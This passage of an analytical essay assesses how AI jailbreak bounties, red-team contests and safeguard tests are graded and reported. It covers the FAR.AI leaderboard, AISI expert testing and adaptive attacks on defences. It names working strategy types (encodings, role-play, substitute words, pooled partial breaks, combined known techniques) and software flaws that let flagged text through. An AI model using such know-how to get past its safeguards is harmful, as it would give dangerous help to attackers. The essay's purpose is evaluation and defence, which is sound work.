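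Existing graders were especially poor at detecting steps in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary procedures from wikiHow and rearranged the steps so that the procedures could no longer work. Three methods that score an answer piece by piece or against a rubric rejected only 2% to 17% of the rearranged procedures they had accepted in the original order. The new grader rejected 61%. The test did not include Anthropic's bounty grader, but that grader counted topics, so misordered steps should not have lowered an answer's score.

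The new grader is not fully reliable, since it still accepted two-fifths of the deliberately flawed answers, and nobody had confirmed that each of those contained a real error. But if the prototype bounty's grader was as generous as the older methods, fewer answers were useful than the published number, and the defence did better than its scores suggest. The demo's universal jailbreak may likewise have given less real help than eight passes imply.

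However, a wrong answer from a jailbroken model is only limited evidence that the next model will be safe. Some jailbreaks damage a model's reasoning, and those errors may persist in its successor. But if the model answered wrongly because it lacked the knowledge, the same jailbreak could extract a correct answer from a successor that has it.

### A task with fifty steps

Anthropic's argument for focusing on universal jailbreaks relies partly on its model of a task with many sequential steps. In the full version, a detailed answer gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing a step, a half-detailed answer 50%, and anything less 5%. An unguarded AI model always gives detailed answers. The guarded prototype gives detailed answers 60% of the time and half-detailed ones 40%, so the attacker's average chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%.

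The attacker must complete every step. Over fifty steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, with the unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about two in a million, with the guarded one, a 36,000-fold reduction. Anthropic sampled outcomes from the model instead of multiplying averages and reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

These very large figures depend on treating each step as independent. The table shows the effect of changing that assumption or a related one. Only the first row uses Anthropic's assumptions.

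| Assumption | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty independent steps | 7.7% | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
| The attacker gets the same level of detail at every step | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |
| The attacker can retry each failed step once | 88% | 6.6% | 13-fold |
| The attacker needs help with only five steps | 77% | 27% | 2.9-fold |

In the second row, the attacker has a 60% chance of a strategy that gives detailed answers throughout and a 40% chance of one that gives half-detailed answers throughout. The average answer is as good as before, but the protection nearly disappears. This is an extreme case, because a strategy of the first kind would be a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one in the bounty. The best entrant got full detail on some questions and not on others. But a strategy that works on one step will often work on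 similar steps, so the actual level of protection must be between those in the first two rows.

Anthropic acknowledges that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions. The third row uses a simple model of this, in which the attacker gets one more attempt at each failed step. It assumes that the attacker notices the failure, still has the materials, and is as likely to succeed the second time. These assumptions are generous for a novice, but they shrink the reduction from 36,000-fold to 13-fold. The last row is for a trained attacker who can do the other 45 steps unaided.

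Anthropic argues, however, that the 60% figure is too high for most attackers, since it comes from the best of more than a hundred participants, who had feedback on their answers and a lenient grader. That seems right. The general claim that unreliable help gets less useful as a task gets longer still holds, but we have no particular number for how much less.

### The dispute over partial breaks

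The day Anthropic announced its results, Willison wrote that he was disappointed by the choice of goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show "concerning gaps" in the protection. Anthropic's argument about what non-experts need is a partial reply to this objection, since a few leaked answers would not get a novice through a task with many stages.

This reply works only if attackers can't assemble a full set of answers from several partial breaks. To address this, Anthropic also counted each participant's answers across all their reports and found that no participant had obtained more than six in full detail.

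But Anthropic combined reports only within each participant, and attackers can also share with one another. Even the hardest question was answered at the half-detail mark in four reports, so a group that pooled its reports would have had a qualifying answer to all ten questions without a universal jailbreak. Some of those answers were probably poor, given how entrants exploited the rubrics. The group would also have had to work out which strategy suited which question, but people on an online forum could do that fairly easily.

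OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty offered $10,000 for getting answers to all ten questions with several prompts, but the terms for GPT-5.5 have no such prize. Anthropic, by contrast, now counts attacks that get answers to only six of eight questions as high-risk vulnerabilities in its measurements.

The reply therefore understates Willison's objection, at least where attackers share what they find. The reply still holds for a novice working alone, but the objection is even stronger for an expert who needs one missing fact. A developer can cover all three cases by publishing how many reports answered one question, how many answered two, and so on, as Anthropic did for the prototype, and adding how many questions at least one participant got answered.

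### What the instructions leave out

A list of questions also steers where entrants look. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much such directions affect what red teams find. They reviewed 228 past exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how narrowly they defined the risk, and whether they contained examples.

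The researchers then ran an experiment with AI models as the attackers. They took real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them against five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category, and 17.3% when they named a specific harm within it. Some differences within these averages were larger. Against GLM-5.2, the largest model in the test, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time under broad instructions and about 5% under either of the narrower ones. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models. Attacks succeeded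 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not.

Feffer and colleagues estimated that the odds of success typically shift by a factor of 1.31 from one target model to another and 1.24 from one kind of harm to another. The first shift would raise a 15% success rate to about 19%, and the second would raise it to about 18%. The choice of harm to look for thus mattered nearly as much as the choice of model to attack. The researchers conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

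An AI attacker may be less likely to cooperate when its instructions name a specific atrocity, but that probably won't deter a person competing for $25,000. The findings about examples are also less certain than those about specificity. Only some of the five original texts came with examples, so any other difference between those texts and the rest could explain the result. The main experiment tested attacks on models with openly available weights, not on a commercial product behind weapons classifiers.

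A jailbreak challenge provides little evidence about harms its questions leave out. Entrants who are paid for getting a model to answer eight questions have no reason to look for dangerous help beyond them. The person who wrote the questions has usually thought about the same dangers as the person who wrote the classifier's rules, so a danger they both missed is absent from the test as well as the defence.

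### From one field to another

A result on chemical weapons is very weak evidence of how well classifiers protect against other misuse, such as cyberattacks. Anthropic trains its classifiers on written rules for a particular field, and the rules for chemical weapons list hacking, counterfeiting and bomb-making among the subjects to let through. Only the model's own refusal training guards against those requests, and it was much weaker in earlier tests. Even if nobody beat the classifiers in a chemical-weapons contest for a year, the contest would not have tested any protection against such requests.

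Results from one field don't fully apply even to neighbouring fields. Anthropic applied its improved method to the broader rules of the prototype bounty, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. That version refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, while the chemical-weapons version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A developer covering more fields must therefore accept more refusals or set looser thresholds, and looser thresholds would make the defence easier to break than the one in the contest. OpenAI's list for GPT-5 mixed biology and chemistry, but its list for GPT-5.5 covers only biology, so a result on the newer list is weaker evidence about chemistry.

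A successful jailbreak is better evidence about other fields than a failed one. The strategies that worked best in the demo included encodings, role-play and substitute words, none of which is specific to chemistry. If one of them gets past the classifiers for one field, a developer should suspect, until someone tests it, that it will also get past classifiers of the same design for other fields.

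### Questions that entrants have not seen

Organisers could remove several of these problems by holding some questions back. Entrants would develop a strategy on a public list, and the organisers would then apply it to the hidden questions. Since the strategy would be fixed in advance, the earlier calculation would apply if the organisers drew the hidden questions at random from a large pool. Entrants would also have to describe their strategy well enough for someone else to use it, which is a good test of whether it is universal.

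A perfect score on fourteen hidden questions would show, at 95% confidence, that a strategy works on at least 80% of the pool. Showing that it works on at least 90% would take a perfect score on twenty-nine. Counting successes would tell the organiser more than requiring a perfect score. If a strategy succeeded on 40 of 50 hidden questions, it would probably work on between 66% and 90% of the pool, and the organiser would learn this whether or not anyone won.

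Hidden questions could also be more realistic, because the organiser would not have to show them to hundreds of people. An outside body could keep the list so that the developer could not train its classifiers on it. However, entrants could not see the answers either, so they would get less feedback and might distrust the grading. Sharing retired questions helps with this. Anthropic found that giving entrants old questions with their rubrics improved the quality of submissions.

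Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions between bounties, but it has so far let entrants see the questions they had to answer. In its automated tests, it kept whole styles of attack out of the classifiers' training, but it aimed all the attacks at ten fixed questions. OpenAI describes its ongoing programme as a "predefined biosafety challenge" that continues from one model to the next. Keeping the same questions makes successive models easier to compare, but invited specialists will come to know the list very well. An organiser could replace half of the questions each time and report results separately for the old half and the new. If entrants did much better on the old half, that would suggest they had learned the questions rather than a way past the defence.

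## Which results reach the public?

Outsiders benefit from a contest's good questions and fair grading only if they learn the result. If developers are more likely to publish when a defence holds than when someone breaks it, a form of survivorship bias makes defences look stronger in the public record than they are, even when every report is true.

An invented example shows how much selective publication can mislead the public. Ten developers each run a contest, and attackers break four of the systems. All six developers whose systems held publish their results, but only one of the other four does. The public sees that attackers broke one system out of seven, or 14%, when the true share is 40%.

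The bias depends on how much more likely a hold is to be published than a fall. In this example, it is four times as likely. If the developers had also published only a quarter of their holds, the public record would be much smaller but accurate on average. A developer that publishes many of its results can therefore mislead readers more than one that publishes few.

### Systems that never face a contest

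Developers decide which of their systems to open to public jailbreak challenges. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened its first biology bounty that same month. A year later, AI Frontiers reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any reporting programmes they have.

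The companies that invite attack are probably the better defended ones. FAR.AI, the non-profit that runs the AI Security Leaderboard, tested four leading models under identical conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Four models are too few to prove a pattern, and the bounties may have improved the defences. Even so, judging the industry by its bounties would mean looking mainly at its better defended companies.

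### Tests without published results

Before its prototype bounty, Anthropic had asked outside organisations and individuals to attack its prompted classifiers, which are general language models instructed to act as filters. Anthropic's announcement gives no results for the other prototypes that Haize Labs, Gray Swan and AISI attacked.

Developers can have an innocent reason for not publishing a prototype's failure. They build prototypes to find out what fails, and a failed prototype never reaches a customer. But when a developer tests several versions and reports only on the survivor, the result will sometimes be due to luck, so readers need to know how many versions it tested. If five equally good prototypes each had an independent 50% chance of surviving their test, at least one would survive 97% of the time.

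OpenAI's pre-release testing raises a similar problem. Its system card for GPT-5.5 reports that experts could get dangerous biological answers from the model itself with sustained effort, and that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from this testing. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes more than a month of attacks by four private firms, with every finding mitigated before launch. OpenAI doesn't say how many jailbreaks either round of testing found. A system should block the attacks it has been patched against, so the final result is much less informative than the number of patches it took.

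### What entrants may tell

The terms of OpenAI's biology bounties for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all contain the sentence "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Entrants may not reveal that they found a universal jailbreak, or, presumably, that they spent 200 hours looking and found nothing.

Outsiders therefore can't reconstruct the result by asking participants. If a developer described an outcome selectively, the people best placed to correct it would have to keep quiet. The agreement restricts the participants, but nothing in the announcements prevents OpenAI from publishing totals.

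Such terms may also stop participants from warning other companies. AI Frontiers points out that participants have no clear permission to report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model is also vulnerable. Anthropic has looser rules for reporting cyberattack jailbreaks. Its disclosure programme for Claude Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement, lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing, and lets them tell other developers. But it pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

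### The break that did not count

A developer can also disclose a break but classify it as something else. Anthropic, for example, attributed the prototype bounty's one apparent universal jailbreak to the software error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it.

There is a good argument for that decision, because the bounty was meant to test whether the classifier could recognise harmful text, and it had. A software fix closes this gap, whereas a classifier that misreads an attack needs more training and may still miss similar ones. A developer who copied the method but used different software around it would learn little from the error.

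But an attacker can exploit a failure in any component. Every product with a classifier also has software that passes text to the user, and engineers change that software for each new app and model. Anthropic could repair this error, but its discovery is evidence that a capable team can miss such errors until an outsider finds them. In a related case, OpenAI reports that a configuration issue in the version of GPT-5.5 it gave AISI prevented the institute from verifying the final cyber safeguards.

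The report should therefore count against any claim that the model and its safeguards together withstood attack. Anthropic makes such a claim in its paper's abstract, where it writes that no red teamer found a universal jailbreak against "an early classifier-guarded LLM". The software error appears only in footnotes.

Anthropic left the caveat about the error out of the main text of its announcement, where it wrote that no participant had got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. The Decoder reported, also without the caveat, that no one had bypassed all the safety measures. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the error, since outsiders would otherwise probably never have heard of it. It could have avoided the ambiguity by stating in the rules whether flaws in the surrounding software would count.

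AI Frontiers argues that developers grading their own defences is a more general problem, because they have an incentive to play down the severity of jailbreaks and often use rubrics that outsiders can't see. No one has shown that Anthropic or OpenAI has rejected a valid jailbreak because of this incentive, but private grading would make that hard to show.

### Finders who never report

Some jailbreaks never reach a developer in a usable form. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote the AI Frontiers article with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI gives for model problems. He attached screenshots of seriously harmful answers but received only an automated reply. Google offers a thumbs-down button and a legal form, but neither has a place to describe a jailbreak method.

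Other people who find jailbreaks have no open programme to enter. OpenAI ran its private campaigns only "periodically", according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), until it made the biology bounty permanent in July. People may also be afraid to report a jailbreak, because trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. Others keep a jailbreak to sell or reuse.

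Companies may also not want to hear about risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a risk could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. They suggest this may be why some emails go unanswered, but they have no direct evidence that it explains the unanswered email to xAI.

### Anthropic's demo and OpenAI's bounties

Anthropic published the results three days after the demo closed. It disclosed all four full passes, explained why it considered one strategy universal and another borderline, listed the general types of attack that had worked, and gave the grader's error rates. A reader who disagrees with its definition of "universal" can count two or four breaks instead.

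OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its biology bounties. Its announcements of July 2025, September 2025 and April 2026 set out the terms but give no outcomes. The July 2026 announcement doubles the reward without disclosing whether anyone had won an earlier one. The GPT-5.5 system card describes only the bounty's purpose, and the safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card covers other outside tests but not the bounty.

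OpenAI does publish some failures. The GPT-5.6 card reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far and expects more. So OpenAI's silence about the bounties doesn't reflect a general refusal to admit breaks.

OpenAI's silence doesn't show that the biology safeguards failed. It would if OpenAI always announced when safeguards held, but the company has announced neither outcome. If it announced one success, people would read its next silence as a failure. The silence is perhaps very slight evidence of failure, since success would make good publicity. But OpenAI also doubled the reward while GPT-5.5 was still in scope, which makes more sense if nobody had yet claimed the first-finder prize. This is weak evidence that the safeguards had held until then.

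### Opposite headlines

Press coverage of the February demo gave readers two contrary impressions within a week. On opening day, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's claim that its method blocks 95% of jailbreaks. The next day, MSPoweruser published *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. By 9 February, one participant had passed all eight questions, and The Decoder reported that "within just six days" someone had bypassed all the security mechanisms.

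The favourable articles appeared before the demo had results, so they relied on the prototype bounty and on automated tests of the newer system. Part of the contradiction therefore comes from reporters treating three tests as one. But the demo's results can also be reported favourably or unfavourably. Anthropic wrote that the system "resisted jailbreaking attempts for five of the planned seven days", while The Decoder's figure of six days describes the same result but emphasises the failure.

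The Decoder's update also came a day too early to include the universal jailbreak, so the article understated the final result, even though it sounded harsh on 9 February.

### When breaks get the attention

The bias can also run the other way, because a break is usually more newsworthy than a hold. Someone who jailbreaks a famous model may post about it on X, while the hundreds who tried and gave up post nothing. If the public heard of all four falls in the invented example but only two of the six holds, the apparent share of falls would be 67% instead of 40%.

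Developers' announcements probably favour results in which safeguards held, while social media and the press probably favour successful jailbreaks. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, because the results concern different systems and different standards of success. For example, a screenshot may show one bad answer, while a contest may report that nobody got a model to answer ten questions. Results are more useful when one organisation sets a fixed test and publishes every outcome, as FAR.AI did with its 1,500 attacks on each of four models.

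The publisher's independence also matters. Gray Swan funds its own public assessments and keeps editorial control, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. But it has ties to the industry, having developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

### The case for secrecy

A published jailbreak for biological weapons helps every attacker who reads it until the developer fixes the weakness, and it may keep working against other companies' models. AI Frontiers accepts this as a serious reason for confidentiality. Disclosure also posed a greater risk to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's bounties targeted products already in use. Anthropic's demo tested a system not yet in production, so describing the successful attacks exposed no live product.

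The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping prompts and harmful answers secret, and perhaps the general type of attack. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of entrants or the hours they spent. Attackers can learn even from a bare count of successful jailbreaks that a search can succeed, and the count may help them choose which model to try. Waiting to publish until the developer has fixed the weakness should remove most of that risk. OpenAI could publish the 2025 results with little risk if it has since fixed whatever entrants found.

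### Proposals for shared rules

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers. They want developers to publish their severity standards and, ideally, let an independent expert review disputed severity grades. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to publish how often it overruled the expert.

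For the longer term, AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer under a limited embargo. Software security has had such a body since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it might gain from a larger role for outsiders, but the proposal closely follows established practice.

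A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports would make it harder for a developer to hide a successful jailbreak. It would do much less to reveal failed attempts, because people report the jailbreaks they find and not the hours they spend finding none. The proposed statistics cover how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long fixes take. Unless they also show how much effort went into testing, a heavily tested model could look worse than one that nobody had tried to attack.

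### What a report should state

To correct for both biases, readers need the information in the table below as well as the result. The table also shows how much of that information Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

| What to state | Anthropic: prototype bounty | Anthropic: demo | OpenAI: biology bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants: how many applied, took part and made a serious attempt | Yes | Partly: counted by questions passed | No |
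| Exposure: hours and queries, and how the organiser counted them | Hours, with a range | Hours and chats | No |
| Rules: system version, active safeguards, questions, feedback, standard for winning | Mostly | Mostly | Partly: scope, number of questions and prize |
| Exclusions: reports and people left out, with reasons | Yes, including the software flaw | Mostly | No |
| All campaigns run on the same defence, with their outcomes | Partly: names some other testers | Partly: names some other testers | Partly: announces bounties, and reports some other tests |

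Almost none of this would help an attacker, and developers should already have most of it. The list of campaigns is the hardest item to trust, because a developer could leave out a test that nobody outside knows about. Medical researchers have the same problem with unpublished trials, and partly address it by registering each trial before it starts. Developers could register every outside test in the same way, listing the system, the rules and the closing date but leaving out dangerous details. OpenAI already does part of this when it announces a bounty in advance, which is how outsiders know that results are missing.

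## Do other tests agree with the challenges?

OpenAI has not published the results of its biology bounties, but other people have attacked the same models and reported their results. FAR.AI has searched systematically for jailbreaks, AISI's own experts have attacked models before release, and a group of researchers has compared human contestants with automated attackers. The results largely agree on which systems are weak but differ on how well the stronger ones resist attack.

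### A search through known techniques

Contest entrants try whatever they think will work. FAR.AI instead listed 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and had software combine them. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The researchers adapted the techniques instead of copying them, because developers tend to block prompts that circulate widely.

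The test used 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per field and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. It tested the rest on 24 different requests and then on all 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that field.

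This rule misses fewer good strategies than requiring a perfect score on a short list. With accurate grading, a strategy that works on 80% of a field would pass this rule almost nine times in ten, but it would pass an eight-question contest that requires every answer only 17% of the time.

The grading was not that accurate, however. FAR.AI's red team read 600 answers and found that the automatic grader had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures. If those errors fell at random, a strategy that worked on 80% of requests would score about 62% and pass roughly one time in a hundred. To score 75% on average, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a strategy that always worked would usually fail.

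The errors can't be quite that evenly spread, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But the published counts are probably too low, as FAR.AI acknowledges, and a count of zero is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears.

Two models did badly despite the strict grading. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations were universal in at least one field, and finding one cost about $58 on average. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count was 18 and the average cost was about $278. The combinations the red-teamer chose were universal far more often, 77% of the time on Grok and 46% on Gemini. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), anyone could find the building blocks of some of these jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching.

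None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one by random search would cost more than $14,200. This result has the same limits as a contest in which the system holds. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random draws is consistent with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal jailbreaks. In a pool of 100 million, the search could have missed about 300,000 of them.

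A limit of $14,200 is not very high, either. It is less than half the budget of the novice described by Clymer and colleagues, and at Schneier's rate it would pay a specialist for about 114 hours. FAR.AI warns that the figure is not a market price and assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. The costs are therefore much more useful for comparing models than for judging whether a particular attacker could afford to break one.

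FAR.AI's search also used only combinations fixed in advance. It excluded dynamic methods, which repeatedly adjust an attack based on how the model responds, because they cost too much to run on this scale. FAR.AI acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. One of the excluded methods comes from AISI, which in February 2026 announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems.

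### Government experts

Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) attack models as a job, often in partnership with the developer. They measure robustness by the working time they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI reports a fortyfold difference between two systems, based on one such time for each, both for biological misuse. On the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On the newer one, the work took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

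The comparison uses only one break time for each system. If breaks come at a constant rate, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer system would appear about 2% of the time even if the two were equally robust. The newer system is therefore very probably harder to break, but the true ratio of their average break times could be anywhere from about 1 to 1,600. AISI also presents the pair as an example of progress, and says progress on other systems has been much more limited.

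Robustness varies by type of harmful request and by developer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at AISI, Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time needed to jailbreak recent models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. According to AISI, some systems answer certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

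Anthropic's and OpenAI's challenges have mostly concerned biological and chemical weapons, which are among the fields developers defend best. The demo's four successful participants needed 50 hours on average. If the thirtyfold gap in Davies's example applied to that system, a comparable jailbreak in a less protected field would take them under two hours.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. Using attacks from the Gray Swan agent challenge, AISI found that a model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them. This gives buyers little reason to assume that a developer's newest model is its safest.

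Davies calls the time to a break a "pretty rough metric". It measures only the first success, so a system with one flaw can get the same time as a system with hundreds. The institute's experts also apply what they learn from one system to the next, and a short time may reflect their practice as much as the system's weakness. Readers can't check most of AISI's times against a contest on the same product because AISI doesn't name the systems in these comparisons. AISI had also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so readers can learn little about how a system compares with others from the fact that AISI broke it.

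### Four tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is a rare example of a named model that has been through several kinds of test. AISI's blog lists no separate report on the model's safeguards, so the account of AISI's findings comes from OpenAI.

| Test | Field | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ongoing biology bounty | Biology | Invited entrants | None announced |
| OpenAI: automated search | Cyberattacks | Software, with over 700,000 hours of computing | Best jailbreak solved 10% of test tasks; 0% after fixes |
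| OpenAI: account of AISI's testing | Cyberattacks | Experts with inside information | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Five fields, including cyberattacks | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques | No universal jailbreak |

AISI often developed its jailbreaks within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and the model seemed as capable as before. FAR.AI tested the same field and found nothing.

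One possible explanation is that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses between AISI's tests and FAR.AI's. By the time it published its account on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, and FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July. But OpenAI had also improved the system between AISI's rounds of testing, and the experts still found new jailbreaks each time.

The experts' access is a more convincing explanation. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see the classifiers' verdicts in real time, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and the reasoning of the model that decides whether to block an answer. They could also use each verdict to improve the next attempt, while FAR.AI's combinations stayed the same. The two results are therefore compatible. FAR.AI found that known techniques, used without adjustment, don't produce a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol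 at any rate it could detect, and the experts showed that skilled people with this access can produce one quickly. Neither test shows how long skilled people would need without it.

Tests of GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on it, but AISI's experts had earlier found one for cyberattacks after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The tests were about two months apart, and OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards in that time.

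OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of eighty years of computing on one A100, a chip common in AI data centres. With blocking turned off, the model could solve 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks when given the best jailbreak from the search, almost the same as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, an attacker using that jailbreak could solve 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI's fixes they could solve none. A few experts working for hours also found universal jailbreaks that got past the safeguards, which suggests that even a very large automated search can't yet replace human testers.

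### People and software against the same defences

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are hard to compare because the attackers had different access and goals. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison by testing people and automated methods against some of the same defences. It studied twelve recent defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. For most of them, the original reports put attackers' success rate near zero.

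For each defence, the researchers chose the automated method they thought most likely to succeed and let it adapt. The software proposed an attack, observed how well it did, and revised it, with a generous allowance of computing. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time:

- Two defences that add protective instructions or markings to the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.
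- A model trained to resist injected instructions went from a 2% failure rate to 96%.
- Among four separate filters, the type of defence most like Anthropic's classifiers, three failed more than 90% of the time and one failed 71% of the time.

The researchers also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On selected defences and scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all. Fixed attacks had succeeded in none of the contest's scenarios.

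If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. The contest is therefore good evidence that a crowd can find a weakness, but we can learn little from it about how hard that would be for the typical participant. Nasr and colleagues also did not match the human and automated attacks for effort, so we can't tell from the figures whether an hour of human work is worth more than an hour of computing.

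Still, the comparison supports the use of contests. Fixed tests had made these defences look nearly perfect, but a few hundred people broke every one they attacked. Surviving a contest is therefore much better evidence of robustness than a low failure rate on recorded attacks. It is unclear how much better this evidence is for weapons classifiers, because the results from human attackers concern prompt injection, which also defeated every agent in the Gray Swan challenge.

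### Why fixed attacks give low failure rates

Nasr and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to how developers use collections of known attacks. Many defences learn from those attacks, and the public collections are small, so a defence can do well on them without resisting the new attacks a real attacker will try. The researchers found that defences with near-zero rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. They conclude that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that evaluators should try as hard as possible to break it.

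OpenAI's 0% is a figure of this kind, since it covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI had already seen and fixed.

FAR.AI's zeros are stronger evidence because the researchers rewrote the techniques before using them, and the same 1,500 combinations produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two other commercial models. The test can evidently find weaknesses where they are common. But as with the older benchmarks, a strong model may resist everything on the list and still be jailbroken by an attacker who adapts.

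The study also hints at how much inside information helps an attacker. One defence relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Automated search broke it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defence. If GPT-5.6 Sol were similar, AISI's access would have sped up the work but would not have been essential. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single research defence and a different kind of attack.

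Nasr and colleagues didn't limit the attackers' computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. Their results therefore can't be used to estimate a novice's chance of success. Most of the defences were also research methods that they tested one at a time, without the account bans and repeated patching of a commercial product. Human attackers' advantage over automated attacks may also have shrunk since 2025. AISI's automated technique came a few months later, and OpenAI has since trained GPT-Red, a model that discovers new attacks and is particularly strong at prompt injection.

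### Where the methods agree

These tests agree best about large differences. In FAR.AI's search, the red-teamer's combinations and the random ones succeeded most often on the same pairings of model and field. Across the ten pairings, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It doesn't name the developers, so readers can't confirm that its weakest systems come from the same companies as FAR.AI's. But both organisations credit the stronger results to sustained investment in layers of defence.

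The tests also agree to some extent about which fields are better defended. AISI found biology better defended than most other areas, and in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of those on cyberattacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 but many for cyberattacks, some costing as little as $24. Part of the difference in FAR.AI's results may come from the grader, which missed three times as many real successes in biology as in cyberattacks.

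The methods disagree about absolute robustness. FAR.AI's search gave reason to hope that GPT-5.6 Sol has no universal jailbreak, but AISI's search found one. Fixed attacks will normally make a strong system look most robust, and experts who can see the defences will make it look least robust. A contest's results should fall between the two, closer to the experts' results if it attracts able people and gives them time and feedback, and closer to those of fixed attacks if most entrants try familiar ideas for a few hours.

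They can't yet rank the strongest systems either. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at zero in FAR.AI's results, and contests on different systems use different questions, prizes and rules. Expert working time could distinguish the two if AISI tested both under the same conditions and published each system's time by name.

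## What should a result change in a developer's safety case?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and later whether to keep selling it, on the evidence it has, even if test results conflict. A contest result helps with those decisions only if an argument connects it to the risk of harm, and a safety case is supposed to provide that argument.

In the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute recommends that developers work through five steps:

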